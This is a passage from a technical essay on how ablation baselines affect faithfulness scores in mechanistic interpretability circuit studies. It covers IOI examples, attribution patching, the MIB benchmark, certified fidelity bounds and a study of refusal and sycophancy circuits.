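Switching to resampling subtracts 0.5 from every score, so the correlation and rank correlation are both exactly 1. But if the threshold for faithfulness is 0.85, A and B pass with means and every circuit fails with resampling. Correlation measures whether the scores move together, so a constant shift doesn't affect it. Rank correlation is also unaffected by any stretching that preserves the order. Correlation is therefore a good summary for a claim about which components matter most, but not for a claim that a circuit reproduces 90% of a behaviour.

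Researchers should therefore report the average difference between the baselines, with an interval, next to the correlation. Because the same prompts run under both baselines, they can average the per-prompt differences, which is often much more precise than comparing two separate intervals. For example, mean ablation might score 85% ± 8 and resampling 79% ± 8. These overlapping intervals look inconclusive, even if resampling scored five to seven points lower on nearly every prompt.

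Reporting the middle half of the scores, along with the worst template, would also reveal opposite changes that cancel out in the average.

### Three possible results for one head

Suppose a researcher believes that a head helps GPT-2 small choose between the two names in an IOI prompt. The full model's logit difference is 3.5. The table shows three possible sets of ablation results, given as drops in the logit difference. Every number is invented and has an interval of ±0.2. The last row gives the largest average drop, under any baseline, for control heads from the same layer.

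| Baseline | All agree | Only zero | Only the counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1.2 | 1.4 | 0.1 |
| Mean over ABC prompts | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Resample from ABC prompts | 1.1 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Counterfactual with swapped names | 2.1 | 0.1 | 1.5 |
| Matched control heads | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

In the "all agree" column, the swap does about twice as much damage as the other baselines. The baselines still agree, because reversing evidence should do about twice as much damage as removing it. The researcher can conclude that the head supplies information the model uses to choose the name, and that this result doesn't depend on a peculiarity of one replacement value. The control heads make general fragility in that layer less likely, although a size-matched null at the head itself would be a stronger test. The researcher would still need rearranged prompts to find out whether the head carries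 a name or a position.

If only zero ablation has an effect, the head's usual output matters, but there is no evidence that the part that varies between prompts does. Later layers may need a constant that the head supplies, or zero may push them into an unusual state. On this evidence, the head doesn't belong in a circuit for choosing between the names, though it may belong in a description of everything the model needs to run the task. A useful next test would be to replace the head's output with an optimal constant. If performance stays intact, the model needs only a suitable fixed value from the head.

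A result in the "only the counterfactual" column doesn't prove that the head is necessary. The model performs almost as well when the head supplies no evidence about the names, but worse when the head supplies false evidence. Simple addition can't produce this pattern, because reversing a head's contribution does no harm if that contribution was zero. Backup heads could produce it if they take over when the head's signal disappears but fail to correct the signal when it is wrong. So could a hidden pathway that responds to the swapped activation.

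Freezing the suspected backups and repeating the mean ablation would help decide between these explanations. If the logit difference then falls by about 0.75, half the effect of the swap, the model was probably using the head all along. Until that test is run, the results support only the claim that the head's output *can* change the model's choice of name.

### The baseline inside an attribution method

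A researcher who finds a circuit with gradients has already chosen a baseline, even if the paper mentions one only in its evaluation. Attribution patching estimates the effect of replacing an activation a with a corrupted value a′ by assuming that the metric m changes in a straight line:

estimated change in m = (a′ − a) × ∂m/∂a

The gradient comes from the clean run. Edge attribution patching (EAP) applies this to an edge by multiplying the change in the sending component's output by the gradient at the receiving component's input. In both versions, the baseline a′ can come from a paired prompt, or it can be a mean or zero.

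The two versions of the two-name model show how much this matters. On a prompt where the first name is correct, the original head writes 5 and the rewritten one writes +1. The gradient is 1 in both versions, so the estimated change in the first name's lead is just a′ − a:

| Baseline | Original head | Rewritten head |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 − 5 = −5 | 0 − 1 = −1 |
| Mean over the task | 4 − 5 = −1 | 0 − 1 = −1 |
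| Opposite input | 3 − 5 = −2 | −1 − 1 = −2 |

With a zero baseline, the original head seems five times as important as the rewritten one. A search that keeps only the highest-scoring components could keep the original head and drop the rewritten one.

The straight-line assumption can also fail. Suppose m = ReLU(a − 1), with a = 0 on the clean prompt and a′ = 3 on the corrupted one. The gradient at the clean value is 0, so attribution patching gives a score of 0, although the replacement would raise m from 0 to 2. Integrated gradients avoids this by averaging the gradient along the path from a to a′. The gradient is 0 for the first third of the path and 1 for the rest, so the score is 3 × 2/3 = 2, which is correct.

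When a method averages along a path, the baseline matters more in one respect: it determines which intermediate states the method examines, as well as the size of the step. Some of those states may never occur on real prompts. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* describes one version that moves the model's input gradually from the paired prompt to the original, and another that moves the internal activation directly. The two versions can give different scores even with the same endpoints.

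### Finding a circuit with one baseline and testing it with another

If a component has the same value on both prompts of a pair, its attribution score is zero and a search with paired prompts leaves it out. This does no harm in a counterfactual evaluation, because the paired prompt supplies the same value. Zero ablation removes that value, so the circuit may fail.

In the opposite mismatch, the search uses zero ablation and the later test uses mean ablation. The search may then fill the circuit with components that supply constants the test would have supplied anyway, which leaves less room for the components that distinguish the answers.

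Using different baselines for search and evaluation isn't always a mistake. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* includes an experiment on subject-verb agreement that doesn't use paired prompts, since many real behaviours have no obvious pairs. The search used a zero baseline, so each neuron's score was its activation times a gradient, and the evaluation used a mean baseline. Even with this mismatch, circuits of MLP neurons needed far fewer parts than circuits built from the outputs of whole MLP blocks, which was the main comparison. But the score of any single circuit depends on both the quality of the search and how well the two baselines match.

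### What the MIB benchmark found

In *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) compared baselines for finding circuits. They ran EAP with counterfactual activations, with means and with optimal constants, then tested every circuit with counterfactual ablation. For each method, they measured faithfulness at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them, and calculated the area between the resulting curve and a perfect score of 1, so an area of 0 is best.

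They also trained a model to contain a known IOI circuit, so they could check the edges directly. The last column gives the score for this model, which is the probability that the method ranks a random edge in the circuit above a random edge outside it.

| Baseline in the search | GPT-2 small, IOI (lower is better) | Qwen-2.5, IOI (lower is better) | Qwen-2.5, multiple choice (lower is better) | Known circuit (higher is better) |
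|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.73 |
| Mean | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.78 |
| Optimal constant | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| None (random circuits) | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.44 |

Counterfactual activations also beat means in the other eight combinations of model and task. Mueller and colleagues expected this, because a search with counterfactuals more closely resembles a test with counterfactuals and picks out the same distinction. The result is good evidence that the search and test baselines should match if the aim is a high score, but poor evidence that searching with counterfactuals finds more accurate circuits, because there were no tests with means or constants to give the other searches the same advantage.

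On the known circuit, where the test doesn't depend on an ablation baseline, means and optimal constants scored slightly higher than the other baselines. This is weak evidence, because the differences are small and come from one specially trained model. Patching every edge exactly, which should be more accurate than estimating the effects, scored only 0.28 there, worse than guessing. Mueller and colleagues suggest that using fewer examples may have lowered their exact method's score, but the low score still leaves the test's reliability uncertain.

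Mueller and colleagues also used a simpler version of Li and Janson's optimal constants. Li and Janson train the constants together with the circuit, so the values adapt to whatever else the search removes. To save compute, Mueller and colleagues first trained the constants to minimise the task loss, then kept them fixed in EAP, so their results provide little evidence about Li and Janson's full method.

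A fairer comparison would be a grid, with a row for each baseline used in the search and a column for each baseline used in the test. Comparing circuits within a column keeps the test constant. A search is more convincing if it does well across its row, because one that does well only when tested with the baseline it used has probably adapted to that baseline. MIB provides one column of this grid.

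The integration path can affect the results, as can the baseline. With the same counterfactual prompts, integrated gradients on the easier science questions with Llama-3.1 scored 0.11 when the path ran through the model's inputs and 0.30 when it ran through the activations. A description of a gradient-based search should therefore give the endpoints, the path and the number of steps.

### Certified interventional fidelity

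Intervals on these scores usually assume that the researcher fixed the number of prompts in advance. In practice, researchers look at results as they arrive and stop when the answer seems clear. Asiaee (2026) proposes a statistical method that allows this kind of early stopping in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*.

The method requires the researcher to write the score as an average over two distributions:

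θ = E[Y(X, I)], with X drawn from the input distribution and I from the intervention distribution

Y is a score between 0 and 1, such as the share of the clean behaviour that a patch restores. The intervention distribution describes which interventions the experiment could have made and how likely each one was. If every ablation draws a random ABC prompt, this distribution includes the rule for drawing it.

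For a number of prompts n fixed beforehand, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality gives an interval of half-width ε with confidence 1 − δ if

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

A confidence interval with a half-width of 0.05 requires 738 prompts per baseline at 95% confidence. Correcting for five baselines by using 99% confidence for each raises this to 1,060, only about 44% more.

Asiaee uses confidence sequences, which are intervals that have a 95% chance of containing the true average at *every* sample size at once. The researcher can therefore check after each prompt and stop at any point without losing the guarantee. A version that adapts to how much the scores vary needs far less data than one based on Hoeffding's inequality. On IOI, it needed 102 prompts rather than 1,875 to certify that a 13-head circuit restored at least 90% of the clean behaviour on average.

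The guarantee assumes that the prompts are drawn independently from the stated distribution, that the interventions also follow the stated distribution, and that the scores have fixed bounds. Researchers may sample suspected failures more often, as long as they choose the sampling rule before seeing each result and reweight the scores to correct for the oversampling. They can't change the baseline partway through and keep the same certificate, because a new baseline changes the quantity θ.

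Asiaee's experiments with compressed image classifiers show how much results depend on the intervention distribution. Each test replaced some hidden units' values with their values from another image, then checked whether the compressed and original networks still gave the same answer. For one compressed network that kept 256 of 512 units, the two networks agreed 99.0% of the time when each unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, and 68.9% when the chance was 50%. Both estimates can be accurate because they measure agreement under different interventions. Asiaee recommends reporting results for a small family of such distributions.

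Prompts in a circuit experiment may not be independent. Li and colleagues do not give intervals over prompts for three of their four symbol orderings, because each of these has only one prompt for a given count and running it again adds no information. Prompts from 15 IOI templates are a less extreme case, but an interval computed from them still applies only to sentences that those templates can generate.

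Clipping scores to between 0 and 1 can also hide overshoot. Asiaee clips recovery at 1, so a patch that restores 140% of the clean behaviour counts the same as one that restores 100%, and a circuit that overshoots on every prompt would receive a perfect certificate. The unclipped scores belong in the report as well for the IOI circuit, whose median score exceeded 100% in one of Miller and colleagues' tests.

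### Naming a circuit after its endpoints

Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu include the baseline in the circuit's name. To study refusal, they started from a known direction in the model's activations that controls whether the model refuses a harmful request. They then used integrated gradients to search for the earlier edges that produce the activation along this direction. They integrated between a normal run on a harmful prompt and a run on the same prompt with the refusal direction removed from every layer.

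A circuit of 699 edges, out of 260,956, recovered 98.8% of the difference on 64 held-out prompts. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu call it a "reconstruction circuit" because it rebuilds the refusal signal after a particular intervention has removed it. Both endpoints used a harmful prompt, so the search never compared a harmful request with a harmless one, and the result doesn't show that the circuit produces the signal without that intervention.

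Their sycophancy results support this caution. When the corrupted endpoint changed only the activation along one sycophancy direction, a connected circuit of 14,656 edges recovered 77.1% of the difference. When they changed the instruction from one that encouraged sycophancy to one that discouraged it, a circuit of 200,000 edges from the input to the direction recovered 82.9%. Edge counts from different searches are only roughly comparable, but calling both circuits "the sycophancy circuit" would hide a large difference in what they explain.

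The same practice would help with older results. "The IOI circuit" could become "the circuit that preserves the IOI answer when the other heads are replaced with their ABC means". This is clumsy in a title, but it belongs in the abstract, so that readers know what a faithfulness of 87% refers to.
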